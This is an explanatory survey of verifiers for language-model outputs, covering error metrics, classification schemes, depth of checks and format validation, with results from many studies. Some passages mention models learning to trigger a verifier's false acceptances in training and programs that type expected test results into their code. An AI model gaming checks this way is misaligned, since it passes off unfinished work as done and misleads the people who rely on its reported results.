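# Kinds of verifier for language-model outputs: surface, semantic, logical and executable checks, and how well each tracks correctness

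## What a verifier is and how its errors are measured

A verifier is a function that takes a task and a language model's output and either accepts or rejects the output. The output might be the answer to a sum, a paragraph of prose, a computer program, or the log of what an AI agent did while booking a flight. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that look for a keyword or test whether a text parses, meaning that a program can read it as well-formed data. Others compare the output with an answer key, run it, pass it to a proof checker, or ask a second language model to judge it. Any of them can be wrong. Many people believe that the further a check goes beyond an output's form to its meaning or effects, the better it tracks correctness. Testing that belief requires defining what counts as an error and how to measure how often errors occur.

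Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, write the function as

v(x, y, z) → {0, 1}

where x is the task, y is the model's output, and z holds values taken from the output beforehand, such as the last number in a page of working. If there is a reference, meaning an independent standard such as an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement, it goes in with z. A verdict of 1 means accept. For a typical mathematics checker, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, lists the steps: extract a piece of text, normalise it, compare it with the reference. Each step is a design decision, and each can fail.

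### Goal, specification and code

"Correct" can mean that an output meets the user's goal, that it meets the specification (the statement of what the verifier tests), or that it passes the code that carries out the test. People confuse these meanings because they coincide in easy cases. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that meets the specification but not the user's goal. The user wants a list sorted, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. A machine can prove that the program meets the specification, even though the program is useless to the user.

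Sometimes the request is ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could be 1, 3, 4 if both 2s are removed. Either reading can be specified precisely, but only the user can say which one is right.

A verifier's code can also fail to implement a sensible specification. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the verifiers that come with several benchmarks for AI agents and excluded all 37 tasks from one, Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In other cases, the code correctly enforces a bad rule. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained agents against written policies for travel, banking and office work. In 71 training runs, an agent finished its task but broke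 a rule, and in 26 of those runs the rule had forbidden a legitimate action.

### What verifiers are for

Benchmarks are the most familiar use. A verifier marks each output, and the share it accepts becomes the model's score.

A system can also draw many candidate answers to one question and submit the one a verifier selects. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, review this as a way to get better answers from a model without changing its weights. However, a system can fail to pick a right answer even when the candidates include one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that repeated samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, include a right answer for 98% of problems on MATH, a set of competition questions, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the samples stays near 43%.

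Verifiers are also used in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, scores responses with a verifier instead of the learned model of human preferences used in the older method. Tulu 3 used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with checkable constraints. A response received a reward of 10 if the verifier accepted it and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the version that most open reasoning models now use. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the verifier gives each a 0 or a 1. Training then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25, the two that passed score about +1.73, and the other six score about −0.58. Training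 makes the first two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the group. The calculation uses only the verifier's verdicts, not whether a response was actually correct, so training also reinforces false acceptances, which are exploitable errors if the model can learn to trigger them.

### Necessary and sufficient checks

A condition is necessary if every right output meets it, and sufficient if every output that meets it is right. A verifier that tests only a necessary condition never rejects a right output, but it may accept many wrong ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had a language model write checks for AIME, an American mathematics competition. One of the model's first attempts tests only whether the response contains a final answer, which wrong responses usually do as well as right ones.

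Checks that test a sufficient condition for correctness err the other way, by rejecting correct outputs. An output that matches a correct answer key character for character is correct, but "120 minutes" does not match "2 hours" even though they mean the same thing. V and colleagues use this example to show what rule-based verifiers miss.

Necessary conditions can be combined until together they are sufficient. For the sorting task, it is necessary and sufficient that the output is in increasing order and has the same items as the input. But a condition can look necessary without being so. This matters because a verifier has to accept every valid solution, while someone solving the task needs to find only one. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, an agent had to write a verifier for a bank's customer-service task. Its list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed,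 so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

### Counting the errors

A false acceptance, or false positive, occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong output. A false rejection, or false negative, occurs when it rejects a right one. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right. Recall is the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts. The Youden index combines the two error rates:

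J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything, or decides by coin toss, has a J of 0. A negative J means that the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right. A format check accepts 590 of the right outputs and 360 of the wrong ones. A string match against the answer key accepts 510 of the right outputs and 4 of the wrong ones. The table shows these results and those for a better model that gets 900 of 1,000 right. Agreement is the share of verdicts that are correct.

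| Verifier | Right outputs | Accepts (right / wrong) | Precision | Recall | Agreement | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | 600 | 590 / 360 | 62.1% | 98.3% | 63.0% | 0.08 |
| String match | 600 | 510 / 4 | 99.2% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 0.84 |
| Format check | 900 | 885 / 90 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 89.5% | 0.08 |
| String match | 900 | 765 / 1 | 99.9% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 0.84 |

The format check has high recall, but it also accepts 90% of the wrong outputs. Its precision rises from 62.1% to 90.8% with the better model only because there are fewer wrong outputs to accept. A verifier that accepted everything would have 90% precision on the same batch. Agreement is an even worse guide, because with the better model the format check scores higher on it than the string match does. J doesn't change, because one of its two rates is calculated only from the right outputs and the other only from the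 wrong ones.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a more practical reason to care about J. If x is the true share of right outputs, the share that a verifier accepts is

recall · x + false-acceptance rate · (1 − x)

so the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J. The two models in the table differ by 30 points. The string match would report a difference of 25.2 points, and the format check 2.5. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated cases in which someone picks one of three judges to rank five models. Picking by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, found the judge that ranked best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain agreement. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about using a model to cut down on human marking: high agreement alone does not guarantee a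 saving.

Some papers report J under other names. Yin and colleagues multiply it by 100 and call it normalised balanced accuracy. Amster and colleagues report macro recall, which is another name for balanced accuracy, so a score of 88 on their scale is a J of 0.76.

It is not the only number worth having, because it weighs the two errors equally and some uses do not. In training, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes the sign of J decide whether more computation can help at all. For choosing among candidates, precision sets the limit. If a system submits a random accepted candidate, Iyengar shows that its chance of success on a given task after N samples is

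precision · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of samples that the verifier accepts. Take a task on which 60% of samples are right. With the format check's error rates, success never gets past 62.1%, however many samples the system draws. With the string match's rates it reaches about 96.5% by the fifth.

These measures assume that the verifier returns a verdict, but some verifiers crash, time out or fail to parse the input. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the verifier returns a verdict. Leaving it out can make a broken verifier look excellent. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran a standard checker of data formats on 80 faulty tool calls (the structured requests by which a model operates other software). The checker accepted none of them, which gives a false-acceptance rate of zero, but it had failed to parse any of the 80, so its coverage was also zero. Yin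 and colleagues give a missing verdict no credit in either direction, though if a verifier catches its own crash and returns "reject", that still counts as a valid verdict. Iyengar uses "coverage" differently, to mean the probability that at least one candidate is right.

### Finding out whether a verifier is right

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which outputs are right, and the obvious method is to ask people. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a blinded audit of 200 cases, half of them valid. Two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the cases. After their disagreements were settled, the verifier had made two false acceptances and two false rejections against the final labels, a rate of 2.0% each. That is a good result, but two errors in 100 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, and the annotators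 disagreed with each other twice as often as the verifier disagreed with the final labels. Experts also miss flaws. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements common to two lists that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", even though an empty list satisfied it.

An easier method is to compare the verifier with a stronger one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses what it calls a golden verifier for this, and states that agreement with it does not establish correctness. The two verifiers may make the same mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Disagreement can also mislead when the two verifiers follow different specifications. Ray compared math-verify, an open-source answer checker, with a stricter program that required a marked final answer. Ten responses gave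 the expected value in prose without the marker, and math-verify accepted them all. The comparison counted these as false acceptances, which is correct only if the task required the marker.

The remaining method builds cases whose correct verdict is known from how they were made. Xin rewrites a correct answer without changing its mathematical meaning, so a verifier that rejects the rewrite has made a false rejection. If an edit does change the meaning, accepting it is a false acceptance. Nobody has to adjudicate each case, which made it practical for Xin to collect 307,420 verdicts from four checkers of mathematical answers.

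A model judge can score well on a constructed test just by spotting which cases were edited, if every edited case is wrong and every unedited case is right. Amster and colleagues therefore added edits that preserve meaning, which make up 1,029 of the 1,854 cases in their test set that a judge should accept. For programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof system, they kept such an edit only if Dafny could prove the two versions equivalent. Without such a proof, the labels can be wrong. In the audit of 200 cases, human judgement overturned 2% of the labels assigned by construction, and the verifier got the same number wrong. Real models also do not produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions, so a constructed test can show that a verifier makes a certain error, but not how often that error will occur in use.

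## Ways of classifying verifiers, and what depth means

Researchers sort verifiers by the property a check tests, by where its standard comes from, or by what it compares the output with. Software testing has an older scheme, based on how a tester determines the right behaviour. A check can rank high in one scheme and low in another, so whether deeper checks track correctness better depends on what "deeper" means.

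### By the property tested

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka sort checks into seven categories. In their system, AutoPyVerifier, a language model writes small Python functions that each test one property. They used the categories to see which kinds of function remained after a search for the best set. Most of the examples below are functions that the system wrote, each listed under the category whose definition fits it best.

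| Category | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format / structure | The shape of the output: sections, fields, delimiters, length | The response has exactly three paragraphs |
| Surface lexical | Keywords, exact phrases and text patterns | The program's text does not contain "probably" or "maybe" |
| Entity / content presence | Whether required items appear, not whether they are right | If the user asked for a taxi, the agent's log shows a successful taxi search |
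| Internal consistency | Whether parts of the output agree with each other | The response does not give two different final answers |
| Semantic / logical correctness proxy | Whether the content is valid, by a rule of thumb | If the problem has large inputs, the program has fewer than three "for" loops |
| Lightweight symbolic / execution / numeric | Correctness, by calculating, solving or running something | The final answer is within a millionth of the reference |
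| Anti-cheating / leakage control | Signs that the output games the check | The program does not have the expected test results typed into it |

One function can fit several categories, because "format" is a property, "execution" is a method and "anti-cheating" is a purpose. For example, a function that counts loops searches the text to make a guess about running time. Each function still gets exactly one label, assigned by GPT-5.4. A manual inspection found about 90% of the labels correct, though the correct label for a function like the loop counter isn't obvious.

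### By where the standard comes from

Verifiers can also be classified by who decided what counts as right, rather than by the property they check. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes six levels on this basis, modelled on the levels of driving automation. It is a single-author proposal, separate from VerifierBench.

A verifier's level depends on three things. The first is where the condition it tests comes from, which may be the model under test, a rule taken from the problem text, an independent source, or a system that can decide the property outright. The second is whether a pass means only that the proposed answers are correct, or also that none is missing. If it also means that none is missing, the third is whether that holds for one property, a whole domain, or everything.

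| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own word | Nothing | A model reports that it has checked its answer |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem or code | The output matches the rule | A parser or a required data format |
| L2 | A known right answer or another independent source | The proposed answers are correct | Substituting a proposed root into an equation |
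| L3 | A property that a program can decide | No answer is missing, for one property | Comparing the proposed roots with the full solution set |
| L4 | A proof system for a domain | The same, across the domain | The part of the Rust compiler that proves memory safety |
| L5 | None exists | The same, for any property | Impossible |

L5 is impossible partly because no program can decide every question about what other programs do. Many questions about the world also cannot be stated formally, and Yin argues that this limits open-ended fact-checking and medical diagnosis to L2.

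The scheme does not count a second language model's answer as an independent source, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Redoing the output's arithmetic is only L1, because it confirms that the arithmetic is correct but not that it was the right arithmetic to do. If a system has several parts, each gets its own level. Safe, for example, checks the steps of a mathematical argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proof checking is L4, but a language model writes the formal statements to be proved, so that part is L0.

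Yin acknowledges that a verifier at a higher level does not necessarily make fewer errors. In one experiment on fictional medical cases, a hand-written rule at L1 or L2 flagged three overconfident diagnoses, and an established clinical score for appendicitis, which replaced the rule and raised the level to L3, flagged the same three. Verifiers at the same level can also perform very differently. Yin rates the checks in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source safety tool from NVIDIA, as L0. In tests with two kinds of attack, run 30 times each, the input check stopped every attack and the output check stopped none.

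It is also unclear how reliably other people could apply the levels, because no independent human raters have tried the scheme. Yin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Language models that rated about 50 verification schemes without seeing Yin's answers agreed with each other at 0.77 to 0.84, but with Yin at only 0.43 to 0.55. The models apply the written rules in much the same way, but they may not apply them correctly.

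### By what the output is compared with

Gupta and Joshi divide verifiers into three groups in their survey of verifier errors in training. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference, using string rules, a numeric tolerance or algebra. Execution-based checkers run the output. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference, as a whole or step by step.

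This scheme puts unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, in the same group as formal proofs, because a computer executes both. Yin's scheme places them two levels apart, counting the result of running a program as L2 evidence and a proof checker as L4. All three groups also require a trusted answer key or test, so they leave out some newer training methods that use neither, such as rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often.

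You can't tell from a verifier's group whether it will err more by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. For example, unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, but many of the tests a language model wrote for one set of software repairs rejected the known correct repair.

V and colleagues sort verifiers by how they are built: hand-written rules, trained classifiers, models that write critiques, reasoning models or symbolic tools. They also separate verifiers that judge only the final answer from those that judge each step. Their scheme is useful to someone building a verifier, but verifiers in the same category, such as two trained classifiers, can test entirely different things.

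### Test oracles

Software testers faced the same problem long before language models. They use the term "test oracle", which William Howden introduced in 1978, for a procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications on the subject into four classes.

A specified oracle checks a program against a formal statement of the right behaviour. For a program meant to square a number, the statement is that the output equals the input times itself. A derived oracle gets its standard from other evidence, such as an older version of the program, a separately written one, or a relation between runs, like the requirement that 3 and −3 give the same result. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the task because it checks only for obvious faults such as a crash. Where none of these is available,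 a person has to decide. Of the publications, 317 cover specified oracles, 245 derived ones and 76 implicit ones. The other 56 are about coping without an automatic oracle.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it tests a sufficient condition for correct behaviour, and complete if it tests a necessary one. They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. Yin uses "complete" differently, to mean that the output leaves out no answer.

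*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) updates the scheme with a review of 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. It separates the source of an oracle's authority from its form and from the mechanism that computes the verdict. Its running example is a function that identifies leap years. A test might assert that 1900 is not a leap year based on a written rule or on what a model learned. The two tests can look identical, but only the first can be justified by citing the rule if someone disputes it.

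In 35 of the studies, the oracle judges correctness against a written description of what the program should do. In 17, it uses the existing code or its tests, so it accepts any bug already there. Another 17 rely only on the model's own knowledge, a class that Barr and colleagues did not need in 2015.

### Two tests of depth

None of these schemes measures depth directly, but two tests give a working definition. A check is deep if its result stays the same when an output is reworded without changing its meaning, and changes when a small edit to the wording changes the meaning. Here, wording includes layout, and a program's meaning is what it does when it runs.

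In the earlier example, where the answer key has "2 hours", a string match fails the test of wording because it rejects "120 minutes", but passes the test of meaning because it rejects "3 hours". A check for the word "hours" fails both, since it rejects "120 minutes" and accepts "3 hours". A program that converts units and compares the results passes both. A check has to pass both tests to count as deep, because even a verifier that accepts everything passes the test of wording.

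A deep check needs to respond only to changes of meaning that matter to the task. If the task is to name a prime number, a deep check accepts both 7 and 11. Depth also comes in degrees, because a check can respond to some changes of meaning and miss others. For example, a consistency check can catch a response that contradicts itself, but it accepts a false story whose details are all consistent.

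A deep verifier can still be wrong. If the answer key has "3 hours" when the correct answer is "2 hours", the program that converts units still passes both tests of depth, but it wrongly accepts "180 minutes" and wrongly rejects "2 hours" and "120 minutes". If depth included correctness, the claim that deeper checks track correctness better would be true by definition.

### Hard cases

The table applies each scheme's definitions to four checks that are difficult to place.

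| Check | Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Yin | Gupta and Joshi | Barr and colleagues | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing code without running it | Format or symbolic | L1 | No group | Implicit | Passes on wording, fails on meaning |
| Matching a number within a tolerance | Numeric | L2 | Answer checker | Specified | Passes both for ordinary numbers |
| Matching a key with text patterns, labelled "semantic" | Lexical, numeric or semantic | L2 | Answer checker | Specified | Depends on the patterns |
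| Asking a model whether an answer is right | Semantic, at best | L0 if it has no reference | Model-based if it has a reference | No class | Depends on the model |

A parser determines whether a text is valid Python. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change the result, and neither does changing a plus sign to a minus, even though that may break the program. The parser's level in Yin's scheme depends on the claim it supports. A successful parse is L1 as evidence that a program is correct, but it fits the definition of L3 for the narrower claim that the text is valid Python, because it settles that claim completely.

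AutoPyVerifier's own parsing check is even harder to classify, because it may rest on a language model's judgement or on one line of text. The system does not let its functions compile or run anything, and they read information that a language model has extracted. The parsing function first looks for a field that records whether the program parses. If that field is missing, the function checks little more than whether the program's last line looks unfinished.

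The numeric match and the "semantic" text pattern are the same function, which AutoPyVerifier selected for AIME, the mathematics competition. Its description requires a final answer that "semantically matches the reference answer". The code uses regular expressions (text-search patterns) to extract a number from each string and accepts if the two numbers differ by no more than 0.000001. This tolerance is harmless on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but on a problem whose answer is 0.0000004 the function would accept 0.

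The pattern can cause errors even with whole numbers. If the final answer is "2^5", the code reads only the 2, so it rejects the answer when the key is 32. If the final answer is "3 or 17", the code reads only the 3, so it accepts the answer when the key is 3. The function passes both tests of depth on plain whole numbers but fails both on these strings, and a reader couldn't tell this from its description.

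A model's judgement is the hardest case to classify. Mughal and Bilal treat judging as a mechanism and classify it by what the model relies on. A judge with a written specification belongs with other specification-based checks, while a judge with nothing to consult belongs in the new class for a model's own knowledge.

Yin has a similar rule, that a verifier's level depends on the source of its standard rather than on what does the judging, but applies it inconsistently. Yin gives NeMo Guardrails L0 because a language model does the judging, even though an application's developer sets the condition. Yin gives DiVERSE, a model trained to judge reasoning steps, L2 because its training labels came from known answers. This inconsistency might help explain why the model raters and Yin disagreed so often.

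No scheme lets us tell in advance whether a model judge is deep. A judge can recognise paraphrases that no text pattern would match, but Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response containing only a colon.

### Which rules a fixed procedure can settle

Anyone choosing a verifier must first decide whether a fixed procedure can check that the rule is met. Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can make that decision in *Not Self-Decidable*. A few lines of code can confirm that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement. If a matter of judgement is treated as a fixed check, software certifies compliance that nobody has assessed. The opposite mistake is to pay for a model's judgement when comparing two dates would be enough.

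The human-labelled part of the study covers 53 rules from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States. One annotator sorted the rules without seeing any model's answers and found that a fixed procedure could settle 20 of them. Two Claude models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B then sorted the same rules. Agreement between pairs of models was weak, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48.

All four models more often made the cautious error, which was to call for judgement when a fixed procedure would do. They did this on 45% to 85% of the rules that a procedure could settle, and wrongly called for a procedure on 3% to 18% of the rules that needed judgement. GPT-4o classified only 4 of the 53 rules as suitable for a fixed procedure, and Claude Opus classified 15. The percentages are rough because there were so few rules and only one annotator.

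Rhodes's main experiment used 832 smaller items, mostly single conditions taken from rules. The models agreed almost perfectly where the right label was obvious, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA guidance, and this time two models leaned towards fixed procedures and two towards judgement. A language model supplied the reference labels for these conditions, so the models' error rates are less certain than their disagreement with each other.

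The direction of error also changed with the material. GPT-4o wrongly called for a fixed procedure on 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgement. It made the same error on 71% of such conditions in rules written for an AI agent that handles credit, and the rate also rose for the other three models. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they mention data fields, such as customer_consent_logged. Code can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent recorded.

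Two of the four models were themselves sensitive to wording. When Rhodes put neutral phrasing around the conditions that the panel disputed, Claude Opus reversed its own label on 33% of them, compared with 5% of undisputed conditions. GPT-4o reversed 44%, compared with 7%. The other two models showed no clear difference.

Longer instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. The share of EU AI Act conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across both sets of regulatory text, the models newly agreed on 71 conditions. The label they agreed on was correct for 57.7% of these, compared with 74.6% if every one had been labelled "fixed procedure".

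The four models were not new when Rhodes tested them, and a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the agent's rules, so the study doesn't show how the strongest current models would do. It still gives a reason for caution about the seven categories and Yin's levels, because language models did much of the sorting in both cases, and models can agree on a classification that is wrong.

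### The argument for deeper checks

In the simplest case, it is easy to show why a deeper check should do better. Let C be the set of right outputs to a programming task, T the set that pass its tests and P the set that parse. Suppose that every right program passes the tests and every program that passes them also parses:

C ⊆ T ⊆ P

Neither the parser nor the tests reject a correct program, so each one's Youden index (J) is one minus its false-acceptance rate. Every wrong program that passes the tests also parses, so the tests' false-acceptance rate is no higher than the parser's, and their J is at least as high. Extending this conclusion to verifiers in general requires four premises.

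A deeper check is a better guide to correctness only if the property it tests lies closer to correctness. That holds in the programming example because the sets are nested, but many properties are not nested. If the question is which city is the capital of France, searching for the word "Paris" is probably a better guide to whether the answer is right than a check of meaning, such as whether the response contradicts itself. When the task is about form, such as writing a response that contains a certain keyword exactly twice, counting the keyword is a complete test, and judging the meaning adds nothing.

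A verifier's code has to test the property it names. AutoPyVerifier's "semantic" match does this for some strings but not others. Barr and colleagues point out that the problem persists even with a formal specification, because someone still has to translate a program's concrete output into the specification's terms. A deeper check often needs more of this translation than a shallow one, which gives it more opportunities to go wrong, but whether it goes wrong more often has to be measured.

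Any check that uses an answer key depends on the key being correct. If the key is wrong, a deep check rejects the right answer however the model phrases it, while a format check is unaffected because it doesn't use the key. The same problem arises when a model supplies the standard. In Yin's own mathematics system, the model under test sometimes declared the condition that the verifier then tested, so the verifier could work perfectly and still confirm the wrong thing.

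Finally, the outputs must not be adapted to the check. Almost every error rate in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a fixed set of outputs, but training and choosing among candidates both favour outputs the verifier accepts. Depth would give little protection against exploitable errors unless getting the meaning right were the only practical way to pass.

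## Surface checks: format, keywords and required content

Surface checks test only an output's form, its wording or the presence of required items, so a false statement can pass them. They should therefore track correctness less well than deeper checks, which are meant to test properties closer to it. In practice, their value varies widely with the model and the task. A format check can be almost useless on a strong model's outputs and moderately useful on a weaker model's, and for some tasks the user wants only correct form.

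### How the checks work

A parser reads a text according to the rules of a format and stops with an error if the text breaks them. The usual format for language models is JSON, which stores data as named fields with values. JSON's own rules cover only syntax, such as brackets, quotation marks and commas. A schema adds rules for a particular use. It lists the fields an object must have and the type of each value, and can also limit a number's range or set a pattern for a string. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as valid if it parses, its outermost layer is an object or a list, and it satisfies the schema.

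The patterns in a schema are regular expressions. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) uses a schema for calendar events in which a start time must be two digits, a colon and two more digits. This pattern accepts 14:30 and rejects "half past two", but it also accepts 99:99. A stricter pattern could exclude impossible times, but no pattern can check whether the user asked for 14:30 or 15:30.

A word-overlap score measures how many words an output shares with a reference. Singh and colleagues put both texts in lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and calculate

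F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

The result runs from 0 to 1, and it becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a threshold.

A presence check searches for a required item, such as a keyword, a person's name, a tool-call argument or a citation. A stricter version also confirms that the item refers to something real, for example by opening a cited link. Neither version tests what the output claims about the item. A response that denies a fact can contain the same keywords as one that states it. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's taxi example, an agent could search successfully for a taxi and then book the wrong one.

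### Valid objects with wrong values

Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared the objects they produced with reference answers. One question is whether two film directors had the same nationality. The correct object lists each director with his nationality, followed by true or false. The 5,324 records come from Wikipedia paragraphs, scanned documents and recorded meetings, but the models received all of them as text, so the test does not measure how well they process images or speech.

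The table shows three of the benchmark's seven metrics for five of the models: the share of objects that are valid, the share of individual values that match the reference exactly, and the share of whole objects that match it exactly. Three of the other four metrics also measure structure, and the fourth is the word-overlap score.

| Model | Valid | Values right | Whole objects right |
|---|---|---|---|
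| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| Interfaze-Beta | 96.7% | 79.5% | 48.0% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

These averages give harder schemas more weight, and the last column excludes the meetings. GPT-5.4 almost always produces a valid object, but fewer than half of its objects are entirely correct. Errors accumulate across values. If an object has four values and each is independently right 80% of the time, the whole object is right only 41% of the time.

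Validity is also a poor basis for ranking models. Schematron-8B produces valid objects more often than GLM-4.7 does, but the share of values it gets right is 7 percentage points lower. On the meeting transcripts, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B passed the schema on 99.1% of records but matched only 15.2% of the values. The best model on those transcripts matched only 23.7%.

The benchmark comes from JigsawStack, a vendor whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranks sixth of the 21 overall. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it matters less for the gap between validity and accuracy, which appears in every model, including the vendor's.

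Exact matching makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. If the reference answer for a deadline is "December 1st", the benchmark marks "First of December" as wrong. Other mismatches are real errors, such as answering "25 to 35" when a product's target market is people aged "15 to 35 years". Singh and colleagues give examples of both kinds but don't report how many there are of each.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) uses more forgiving scoring that tolerates small differences in amounts and accepts names that mean the same thing. It tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents. On sports results documents, 27 of 30 outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because one field can hold a long list of athletes, and the scorer penalises differences in the list's structure even when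 most of the values are right.

Of the 103 invalid outputs that Ferguson and colleagues found across all their documents, 31 failed because of a comma before a closing bracket, which JavaScript allows but a strict JSON parser rejects. Some of those 31 may have held the right data, but all scored zero. More lenient parsing can avoid some false rejections. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) uses a regular expression to extract the JSON object from any surrounding prose.

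### Forcing an output to pass

Software can also make sure an output passes by using constrained decoding, which blocks any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema as the model writes. Ray tested whether this changes the answers as well as their form.

In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved 1,000 small problems each, such as two-step sums and true-or-false logic. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the software enforced a schema.

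| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Some of the rise in valid-but-wrong outputs was inevitable, because fixing the form of a malformed, wrong output makes it valid but leaves it wrong. But the share of correct answers also fell by almost half, so the schema introduced new errors. A program that tests only validity would still report a large improvement.

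A calendar test shows this more clearly, because form was never a problem there. A user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Under the enforced schema, the model writes an object with the right tool, date, start time, attendee and topic, but sets duration_minutes to 180. The validator accepts the object because the schema only requires that field to be a whole number of at least 1, and a calendar program would book a three-hour meeting.

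A stricter schema with a maximum of 120 minutes would catch this error, but it would also reject a genuine request for three hours. The same schema applies to every request, so it cannot specify that this user said 30. Ray found the error with a separate program that compares five of the object's arguments with the values in the request.

Ray ran 200 such requests through Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every object was valid both when the prompt asked for JSON and when the schema was enforced, but the share that were right fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the schema. Of the 104 wrong objects produced with the schema enforced, 102 had the wrong duration and no other error.

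Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem first and then putting the answer into the required format. In the calendar test this kept accuracy at 91.5%, but that result was almost guaranteed because the second step only rewrote objects the model had already produced. Better evidence comes from a smaller study of four models, in which 40.7% of answers were correct when the models answered first, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

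The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2.5-3B, still lost 15.3 points of accuracy under the schema. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B gained accuracy, because it had done so badly when the prompt only asked for JSON. Ray does not claim to know at what size the loss disappears.

Tenckhoff and colleagues found a similar trade-off in larger models. They tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on 995 messages, such as requests for sick leave. Adding an enforced schema to a prompt that already contained the schema cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18, but mistakes such as wrong values rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of that rise occurred because an output that cannot be parsed has no values to mark. But the number of fully correct objects also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 433 to 364.

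Singh and colleagues enforced the schema on the meeting transcripts with three newer models and found almost no effect on the values. They scored every invalid object as zero, so dividing each model's score for values by its share of valid objects gives a rough score for the valid objects alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this was 27.6% without enforcement and 28.2% with it, and the other two models changed by less than one point. Enforcement increased the number of valid objects from the two Gemini models but reduced it for GPT-5.4.

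Whether enforcement harms the answers therefore depends on the model. But whenever enforcement works, every output passes the check, so passing no longer helps distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

### Overlap with a reference

Word overlap with a reference solution is a weak check on whether code is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of Python problems with unit tests. They scored working and failing programs with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and found that the scores did not reliably separate the two groups. BLEU can give a high score to a program broken by one wrong character and a low score to a working program that shares few words with the reference.

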